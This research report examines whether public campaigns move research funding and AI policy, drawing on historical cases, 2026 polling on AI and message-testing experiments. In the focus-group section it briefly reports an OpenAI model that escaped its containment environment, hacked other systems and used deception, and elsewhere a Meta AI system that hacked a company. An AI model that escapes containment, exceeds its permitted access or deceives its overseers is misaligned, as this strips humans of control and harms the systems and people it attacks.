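Less famous forms of pressure came earlier. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* (Padamsee, 2018) describes how gay community groups and organisations for people with haemophilia mobilised in the first years of the AIDS epidemic, while the Reagan administration resisted spending. Every year from 1982 to 1989, Congress provided much more for AIDS than the White House requested. Hudson's death made far more people worry about the disease, and spending doubled in the same fiscal year. But the number of cases was also rising fast, and the discovery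 of the virus had given scientists a specific target to study, so we can't determine precisely how much of the increase was due to activism.

AIDS research got its money in much the same way that Hegde and Sampat found for rare diseases. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991), NIH normally waited for scientists to send in good proposals, which proved too slow. From 1986 Congress set aside money for AIDS, and NIH commissioned research itself. That year contracts took 53% of its AIDS budget, compared with about 6% of the budget for everything else. Direction from Congress could also go wrong. In 1990 Congress told NIH to spend $40 million on children with AIDS but provided no new money, so NIH took the money from trials for adults.

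ACT UP's clearest achievements were changes in how the government used its research money. The group won wider access to experimental drugs and shortened drug approval by two years or more, and activists persuaded agencies to include patients in their decisions.

It also gave other patients a model. The National Breast Cancer Coalition, founded in 1991, collected about 600,000 letters and asked Congress for $300 million more for research. A budget agreement prevented Congress from moving defence money to NIH, so Congress put $210 million for breast cancer into the Pentagon's 1993 budget. This is better evidence that public campaigning brings money to research than either of the two more famous episodes, because the campaign asked for a specific sum and got most of it within about a year.

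### Research in place of rules

Governments sometimes pay for research because it is cheaper than dealing with the problem. In 1980 Congress created a ten-year programme to study acid rain, which forms when pollution from sources such as coal-burning power plants mixes with moisture in the air. Canada, environmental groups and north-eastern states wanted the plants to cut emissions. In 1983 the head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, proposed limited cuts, but the White House objected to the cost. In early 1984 President Reagan offered to double the research budget instead.

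The programme spent more than $500 million on research over the decade. Campaigners had asked for regulation, but Congress passed no law requiring large cuts in acid rain pollution until November 1990. The research may not have caused the delay, because coal states and utilities had powerful allies in Congress, including Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate Democrats for most of the decade, and a law might have failed anyway. But the programme let the administration say that it was acting while it waited for better evidence. The programme's final assessment came out after the law had passed.

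Climate research followed a similar course. In June 1988, during a severe drought and heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to act on the greenhouse effect. Once in office, he resisted binding limits on emissions and made climate research a presidential priority. The reported budget of the US Global Change Research Program rose from about $134 million in 1989 to more than $1 billion in 1992. Those figures overstate the growth, since agencies counted existing projects under the new name and much of the money was for NASA satellites. Officials had also begun planning the programme in 1987, before the heatwave.

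The Senate unanimously passed the law establishing the programme in 1990. In 1997 it voted by almost as wide a margin against joining a climate treaty that exempted developing countries. Senators who wanted emission cuts and senators who opposed them could both support research. Such broad support helps a campaign for research funding, but a campaign for regulation can fail because legislators may approve a large research budget instead of regulating.

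### Asteroids

Almost nobody has marched about asteroids. In July 1994, while fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 were hitting Jupiter and leaving dark marks as large as the Earth, a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find objects that might hit us. Astronomers had a plan ready because they had proposed a telescope survey in 1992, after an earlier near miss led Congress to request a study.

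In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. For most of the next decade it spent only about $4 million a year on the search, and it reached the goal around 2011. Later budgets were much larger, especially after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people.

The public had some interest in asteroid impacts. Two disaster films about them came out in 1998, and in polls about NASA's priorities, a majority of Americans name watching for asteroids as a top priority. But there is no sign that anyone votes on the issue. Expert advocacy and a focusing event were enough to start the programme without a public movement, perhaps because $4 million is a trivial sum to Congress, though they did not quickly produce a large programme.

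### Campaigns that stopped experiments

Public campaigns can also prevent research. Some scientists want to study stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Harrison examined two cancelled experiments and estimated that public advocacy raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points in one case and 10 to 30 in the other.

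The first was SCoPEx, a Harvard project funded by billionaires and private foundations. In 2021 the researchers planned a test flight of their balloon in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and several Swedish environmental groups wrote to demand that the researchers cancel it, citing "risks of catastrophic consequences" from the technology. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and the university ended the project in 2024. Given the timing, the letter is the most likely cause. Harrison also notes that the story attracted the press because it set Indigenous groups against a rich university backed by Bill Gates.

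SPICE, a British project, planned in 2011 to spray water from a hose attached to a balloon. More than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter opposing the test. The team had already postponed it earlier on the day the letter appeared, partly because it expected opposition. When the team cancelled the test in 2012, its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent application. The project's laboratory and computer work continued.

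Both experiments were harmless in themselves, but opponents feared that the research would make the technology easier to use later and weaken efforts to cut emissions. Research on a risk is much easier to support when it looks like protection, as a telescope survey does, than when it looks like a step towards the danger. Universities are also easier to pressure than companies, and people who live near an outdoor test site can object. The effect of this opposition may not last, however. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the planet, including some small outdoor experiments.

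### When campaigning raised research money

Campaigns brought in the most money when almost nobody had a reason to oppose them. Even the scientists who fought Lasker's bill wanted a larger cancer budget. Best observes in *Common Enemies* that mainstream disease campaigns have protected this consensus by focusing on awareness and research and not challenging corporate interests. A campaign that asks for both research money and strict limits on an industry loses some of that advantage.

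New funding also required a government agency that could receive it and scientists who could use it. Cancer, AIDS and asteroids each had both. Where these existed, a few well-placed people could often start a programme by themselves, as Fogarty and Hill did, or as Nunn and Lugar did to secure Soviet weapons. Public pressure seems to have affected the size of a programme more than whether it existed. A year of the asteroid survey cost about as much as NIH spent on AIDS every two days in 1990.

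Public support may be most useful for protecting a budget. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's funding by 40%. Both the House and the Senate recommended small increases instead, according to *Keeping Hope Alive*, from the American Association for Cancer Research. In a request for 2027 funding, the Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research listed 552 member organisations, including patient groups, universities and companies. AI safety research has far fewer organised supporters, and it does not yet have an equivalent of the patients cured by medical research.

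## How worried are people about AI, and does it affect their votes?

In 2026 most Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only about 1% called AI the most important issue. Polls on AI often seem to contradict each other because some measure how concerned people are about AI and others measure how important they consider it compared with other issues.

The most reliable surveys pick people at random from nearly the whole population instead of relying on volunteers who sign up online. This matters more than it used to. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents and synthetic AI surveys among the polling problems in 2026.

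### What Americans expect from AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two random-sample surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. In the first, from February and March, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, 42% expected a negative effect, and 32% expected an equal mix. In the same survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. In the second, from June and July, 39% expected a negative effect and 68% said the government had done too little, but changes that small could easily be due to chance.

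Some people who are optimistic about AI still want more regulation. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect said the government had done too little. Among Republicans, 53% said the same, even though their party held the presidency.

The harms most people expect from AI affect daily life. In the summer survey, 69% expected AI to damage privacy and data security, 61% children's safety online, 58% jobs and 51% the accuracy of online news. Across the two surveys, the centre asked about 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where more people expected good effects than bad. Loss of control over AI wasn't on the list, so these surveys can't show how that fear compares with the others.

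Many people expect AI to hurt other workers more than themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. But only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked employed people about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, 41% said they were worried.

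Opinion moved fastest on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. These increases are far too large to be chance. Gallup also found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre in their area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

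### How high AI ranks

The share of voters who seem to care about AI depends heavily on what they have to compare it with. A Fox News poll in May asked how urgent AI regulation was, without making respondents choose between AI and other issues (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about new AI laws alongside other possible priorities for Congress (Sanders and Catalini 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

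Three other polls made people pick one or two issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes one for the magazine The Argument. The others are Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026). The Navigator poll covered likely voters in competitive congressional districts.

| What voters said about AI | Share | Source |
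|---|---|---|
| Regulating it is extremely or very urgent | 77% | Balara, May |
| New laws on it should be a high priority for Congress | About 40% | Sanders and Catalini, October |
| It is one of their top two issues | 6% | Jain, May–June |
| It is one of the two biggest issues facing the country | 4% | Echelon Insights, June |
| It is the most important issue for Congress | 1% | Navigator Research, May |

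All five figures can be accurate, since a voter like Ruth, who worries about AI but votes on grocery prices, could agree with the first statement and none of the last three. The October figure is the most encouraging for campaigners because about as many voters gave priority to AI laws as to investigating the Trump administration, and fewer gave it to ending military aid to Israel. But about 80% of voters gave the same priority to the cost of living and about 70% to ending the war with Iran.

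AI did no better when voters could answer in their own words. In July, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. Its *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer that at least 4% gave, and AI isn't among them. The five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues showed that the pattern isn't limited to the US.

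The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters shows that even an extreme fear of AI can have little effect on how highly voters rank it as an issue. While 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, 25% said so without naming AI as one of their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely named AI as a top-two issue, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else, and the small difference could come from rounding.

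Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Alternatively, many of the 27% may never have considered the question before and may not believe their answer the way they believe that food is expensive. Either would explain why they resemble Ruth. The poll also found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but supported a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the industries already most exposed to AI. This fits Jain's explanation, since people seem more willing to restrict AI where its effects are already visible.

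### Why the gap matters to a legislator

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. That figure alone doesn't show that supporting AI regulation wins votes, because people can have this preference without it changing whom they vote for.

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 1% of them choose a candidate because of AI. If 80% of those 3,000 voters want stricter rules, a candidate who supports the rules gains 2,400 votes and an opponent who rejects them gains 600. The difference is 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race. This overstates the effect, because many of the 2,400 would have voted for the same candidate anyway.

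Senior congressional staff seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey published in the spring, asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Staff who don't expect AI to be a top issue for voters have little reason to act on the wide support for AI regulation.

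Voting on AI is also hard when the parties' positions aren't clear. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes Democrats as lacking a unified plan and Republicans as divided over how fast to build the technology. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Different parties led on AI in two September polls. Republicans led by 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild reports, and Democrats led by 42% to 29% in a Quinnipiac poll two weeks later. Opinion could have shifted between the polls, but 29% of people in Quinnipiac's poll saw no difference between the parties or had no opinion, while at most 18% chose neither party in the Times/Siena poll. Many voters probably have no settled view, so the way a pollster handles undecided people can change which party appears to be ahead.

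A legislator might still act on an issue that few people vote on, in case more voters start to. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls didn't show how much overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Fear of public anger also made presidents more reluctant to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. But that fear gives an ordinary member of Congress less reason to support an AI bill, because voters may never connect a future accident with how the member voted years earlier.

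### How wording and sponsors change the numbers

Advocacy groups' polls tend to report more support for regulation than Annenberg's, but the difference doesn't necessarily come from biased samples. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), reports that 81% of voters in competitive Senate states and House districts favoured "guardrails" on AI, while only 6 to 8% preferred no regulation. In Annenberg's first survey, 65% said the government had done too little.

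The two results are compatible. Annenberg let people say that the government had done "about the right amount", and 26% did. Someone content with existing rules can still prefer guardrails to no regulation, so AIPI's 81% probably includes many such people and doesn't show that 81% want more regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 8% said the government had done too much, which is close to the share who preferred no regulation in AIPI's poll. The polls surveyed different populations, but both suggest that few Americans want less regulation.

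Neutral pollsters get numbers like AIPI's when they make people choose between two options. In a Fox News poll in May, voters preferred protecting the public interest to promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an earlier Fox News poll in which voters preferred careful development to manage risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China, again by about eight to two. A person who wants both safety and a lead over China has to pick one, and the result doesn't show how much of the other they would give up.

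Sponsors influence which poll questions people hear and which results reach the press. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath's memo for the Rainey Center, a policy group, reports that 81% of voters say it is essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. The question is nearly useless for measuring whether AI will affect votes, because it combines two subjects and hardly anyone would say that a candidate shouldn't have a plan.

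Differences in wording can also create the appearance of a trend where there is none. *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* (Smith, 2026) describes an NBC News poll from March in which 57% of voters said the risks outweighed the benefits and 34% said the opposite. Comparing this with Annenberg's summer survey, in which 39% expected a negative effect, could suggest that pessimism fell by 18 points in a few months. But Annenberg offered "equal" as an answer, which about a third of people chose. On Annenberg's own repeated question, the fall was about two points, within the margin of error. A reported collapse in fear of losing control of AI would need the same check, because two percentages show a change only if pollsters asked comparable groups the same question.

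People change their answers even when the wording of the question stays the same. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, and the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's effect on the country and 0.55 on local data centres (1 would be a perfect match). Some of the change in answers on data centres reflects a real shift in opinion, but much of the rest probably comes from people still making up their minds.

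### Did AI become more salient during 2026?

AI probably became more important to voters during 2026, but there is no good estimate of how much. Pollsters had barely begun to measure its importance. Navigator Research's four earlier surveys, from February 2025 to February 2026, didn't list AI as a possible priority for Congress. The polls that show AI at 1% to 6% all date from May and June, before warnings from AI company employees drew heavy coverage in September. The October figure of about 40% comes from a much easier question, so comparing it with those polls doesn't show whether AI became more important to voters.

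AI had not become one of the main issues by the election. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in early October called the economy very important to their vote, followed by the future of democracy at 73% and healthcare at 68%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led Gallup's list in late October. AI could have risen from 1% to 5% without changing the top issues in either poll, but that would still be a large change for candidates in close races.

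Concern did grow about some specific harms. Fear of losing work and opposition to data centres both increased, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans also became more worried over the past year about AI's effects on the environment.

Data centres are the part of the AI debate most likely to lose politicians votes. In Pew's autumn survey, 61% of voters said they disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, and only 8% liked them. Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them. Voters who dislike an official may not vote against them, but their dislike is closer to a threat than a poll answer that AI regulation is urgent. However, politicians can respond by blocking a local data centre while doing nothing about how companies test their most capable models.

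## Which messages about AI risk change beliefs or lead people to act?

Voters who dislike data centres and voters who fear extinction might support the same AI law, but a campaign has to decide which group to address first. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes civil society groups as divided between those working on immediate harms and those that put extinction first. Researchers have tested both kinds of message on more than 25,000 people. Warnings about extinction make people more worried about it, but they came last in two studies that compared how well different warnings motivate people to act.

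### Warnings about extinction and what people believe

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 500 people before and after showing them media items about the risk of extinction from AI. More of them named AI as a possible cause of extinction afterwards. Few Americans mentioned AI unprompted at the time, so the argument was new to most people. But people who have just seen an item about AI ending humanity will naturally mention AI when asked how humanity might end, whether or not they believe the item.

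A talk at Harvard in March 2026 seemed to have a large effect on the audience's beliefs. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes summarising the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

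Those two figures overstate the change. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so the median could jump by 20 points when a few people moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. This suggests a talk mostly persuades people who haven't heard the argument before, although the groups are tiny.

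The audience was also very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was one of its two authors. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, though the survey was anonymous.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions about individuals. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate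 harms or about its benefits.

Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried people much more overall. This is good evidence that one worry does not push out the other in a reader's mind. It doesn't rule out that one issue displaces the other in newspapers, which have limited space, or in parliaments, where committees have limited time and perhaps only one AI bill will pass in a session.

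How a message describes a harm also matters. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that this explained the difference. A campaign about chatbots and children can apply this finding by naming a child, but a campaign about extinction has no victims to name.

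### From concern to action

The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The group randomly assigned participants to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting mobilisation index, messages about environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

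In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek charitable grants, the group planned to measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the most effective message at 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, the 14 for extinction doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, and the gap between the scores doesn't show how many more people one message would mobilise.

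A rescaled index can make a modest difference look enormous. In a hypothetical example, 23% of people would sign a petition without reading about any harm, 24% would sign after reading about extinction, and 30% would sign after reading about the environment. The gains are one and seven percentage points. An index that set the largest gain to 100 would give extinction a score of 14, although the two messages would differ by only six signatures per hundred readers.

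Environmental messages may do well because they give people something obvious to do. A data centre needs planning permission, so a worried resident can go to the hearing. Someone who has just learned that AI might end humanity has no obvious next step.

The harm that worries people most also isn't necessarily the one that makes them act. Social Change Lab found that people worry most about AI-enabled warfare, but environmental harms ranked highest when it measured willingness to act. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how*, a page about a tool for testing campaign messages, draws this lesson from the trial. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) mistakenly conclude from the finding about worry that warfare is the most likely to prompt protest.

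### Jobs come first in one test and do little in another

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs ranked first overall, children also did well, and existential risk came last, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

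This method, known as maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well because people can't rate them all as important. But it doesn't measure how many people each message would persuade. If a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to write to their representative and one about extinction would persuade 11%, the extinction message could lose nearly every comparison despite being almost as effective. The ranking could also be the same if neither message persuaded anyone to write.

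With only three messages per theme, the results may also depend on how well the researchers wrote each one. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, did badly enough to lower the result for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the style of the message, but three messages are too few to show that no warning about extinction could do well.

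A larger experiment gives less reason to expect messages about jobs to mobilise people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned most participants to read a statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of automation and AI. Among the rest, who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

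| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce jobs and worsen working conditions | +6.7 | No clear change |
| The effects are uncertain and could go either way | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| AI will raise productivity and create jobs | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements, which few safety campaigners would use. The pessimistic statement, which is more relevant to campaigners, made people want action from politicians but did not make them more willing to sign anything.

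One possible reason is that the message contained little news, since 66% of people already expected AI to reduce employment. Trippenbach and colleagues heard another possible reason in focus groups, where people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who responds to a warning about AI by retraining has taken it seriously but has not put pressure on legislators.

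Around 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they couldn't test whether any statement affected real signing. They also had to put the petition link at the end of the survey, when some people were probably tired of it. The much higher signing rate in the British trial may therefore be due more to how the researchers presented the petition than to the messages.

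### When a warning comes with a real incident

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, and only later turned to catastrophe.

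The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The claims about catastrophe, which had seemed speculative in July, now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

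Engagious credits the incident with a sizable effect, which is believable, but the test can't isolate that effect because the August script had other changes. It included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and a weak line about AI making people dumber was replaced with a more popular one about AI being dehumanising. The summary omits the number of participants and their scores. Participants always heard about current problems before the catastrophe section, so the test can't show that this order works better than any other.

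In an online experiment on AI's energy use, the economist Abel Brodeur found that negative messages raised support for regulation, and that it made very little difference whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. The executives' warnings might still have failed because of who gave them, since people who sell AI have more to gain from talking it up than scientists and journalists do.

Some campaigns already start with incidents. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires* (2026), a petition from August, opens with the news that an AI system belonging to Meta had hacked a real company, then asks the European Union to work towards a temporary pause on the most powerful systems. Incidents like this blur the line between present and future harms, because they have already happened and suggest that worse could follow.

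### The argument for leading with near-term harms

Trippenbach and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument that campaigns should lead with harms close to people's lives. It has four premises:

1. Governments won't adopt strong safeguards unless a large part of the public demands them.
2. Warnings about extinction will not produce that demand.
3. Warnings about jobs, children and other familiar concerns can produce it.
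4. The laws that result will also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The first premise is the general claim that public concern is a precondition for legislation. Past cases support this for some kinds of law but not others. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. People who reject the premise have much less reason to care which message is most popular.

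Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the second premise: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three are plausible, but the message test didn't check any of them. Campaigns against nuclear weapons also reminded people of their own death and still drew huge crowds. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was easier to imagine because people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

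Supporters of the argument also cite a Seismic Foundation survey in which fear of losing control of AI appeared to fall from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings became more common. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, say this fear has held steady in various polls. The apparent fall may come from comparing different questions, so it is weak evidence that the warnings failed.

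A more serious problem for the second premise is that tests of average reactions can miss the people who build movements. Suppose one message gets 20% of listeners to sign a petition and nobody to volunteer, while another gets 5% to sign and 1% to volunteer. The first message would do better in a test that counts signatures, but a new organisation might need the second. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, including themselves. They regard that community as unusual, and they are probably right, but people who organise movements usually differ from the average listener.

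The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Messages about concrete harms did better than messages about extinction in both direct comparisons, but the results differed on which harm to emphasise, so a campaign can't assume that every familiar harm will mobilise people. Job loss came first in the American ranking, scored well below environmental harms in Britain, and did not make people more willing to sign petitions in the three-country experiment. Messages about children did well in the American ranking, while those about relationship harms scored only 38 in Britain. However, a message about relationships in general may alarm parents less than one about their own child.

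### Would the resulting laws reduce catastrophic risk?

The fourth premise has the least evidence. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, agrees that complicated arguments about losing control of AI are unlikely to create a mass movement. Such a movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and inequality, and on hostility to technology companies. Its message would then have to suit everyone who joined for these reasons, and they may not want what safety researchers want.

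Battiston and colleagues' survey shows how this could happen. Participants chose from nine policy responses to automation and AI, including a tax on robots, a minimum wage, unemployment benefits and more training. Only one option, stronger regulation of AI and social media, could plausibly cover tests for dangerous abilities. A campaign about jobs could win most of the other eight without making the most capable models any safer.

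Engagious found more encouraging evidence in its July focus groups, where participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If people will accept such measures for everyday reasons, a campaign doesn't have to convince them that AI could kill everyone. But accepting a policy in a focus group is much easier than voting for a candidate because of it, and legislators may drop a measure that no organised group is fighting for.

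Supporters of near-term messages also argue that a narrow law can be broadened later. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm content online. Her death helped build support for the Online Safety Act of 2023, which also covers many other harms. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that in early 2026 the government said it would tighten the act to include AI chatbots. This came after Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of people, including children.

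The Online Safety Act shows that a law can expand long after the event that helped bring it about. It now covers more ways that online services can hurt their users, but it does not address whether a company can keep control of an advanced model. A campaign concerned with both problems would do better to ask from the start for measures that help with both, such as independent testing and incident reporting, than to hope that legislators will add the second later.

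### What short tests can miss

Most of these studies measured opinion within minutes of a single message. Real campaigns repeat their messages, so the studies could underestimate their effect. Awareness of extinction risk rose in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys over several years of coverage, though many things besides campaigning changed in that time.

A single test can also overestimate the effect of a campaign. Participants are paid to read the message, whereas most people would scroll past it. Battiston and colleagues also made participants answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. They surveyed 2,991 of them again a couple of months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in policy preferences. The second survey was smaller and came after the American presidential election, so it could have missed a modest effect. Even so, it provides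 no evidence that one persuasive message changes opinion for long.

None of the experiments shows that a message about AI risk changes opinion for years, alters how people vote or leads to a law. Most measured concern or support for regulation and did not ask people to rank AI against other national problems, even though its low ranking is the main political obstacle. A British trial of news about disruptive environmental protest suggests that measuring only concern can miss a change in priorities. According to *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, people who read an article became more likely to name the environment as a top national problem, but their concern about climate change and their intentions to act did not measurably change.

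Many of the researchers also have an interest in the answer. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that include the campaign agency Blue State. Engagious is a message-testing company. The Social Change Lab planned to use its results to advise AI campaign groups. Its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, so some readers may be wary of a result that ranks the environment first. But its trial was randomised and preregistered, which limits how far the researchers' preferences could have affected it. Soares and the Existential Risk Observatory may instead favour messages about extinction, since Soares was promoting a book about it and the Observatory exists to spread awareness of it.

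The two largest experiments, by Hoes and Gilardi and by Battiston and colleagues, came from academics with less at stake. The first removes one objection to talking about extinction, and the second casts doubt on the assumption that talking about jobs will get people to act, but neither gives campaigners a message that works.

### Messages for legislators

All of these experiments tested ordinary members of the public, and a warning about extinction that scores poorly with them may still persuade legislators. ControlAI used such warnings to help persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to support its campaign publicly. Politicians in a private briefing can ask questions for half an hour, and their job includes preparing for unlikely disasters. The Harvard audience also had an hour with the argument, whereas survey participants saw only a short message.

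Campaigns could therefore use different messages for voters and legislators. But a legislator who hears about loss of control from a lobbyist, and only about jobs and electricity prices from constituents, has an electoral reason to act on jobs and prices first. For public pressure to make politicians act on catastrophic risk, at least some of the public has to ask them to act on it.

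## Have campaigns changed AI legislation?

Campaigners have been asking governments to act on advanced AI since 2023. By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws on frontier models, while the US Congress and the British Parliament had not. Campaign groups helped bring about some of these laws, mostly by drafting bills and lobbying for them. Wider public pressure had its clearest effects elsewhere, on rules for chatbots that children use and on a federal plan to stop states from regulating AI.

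### Letters, groups and marches

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major company paused. That May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which did not commit them to any specific action.

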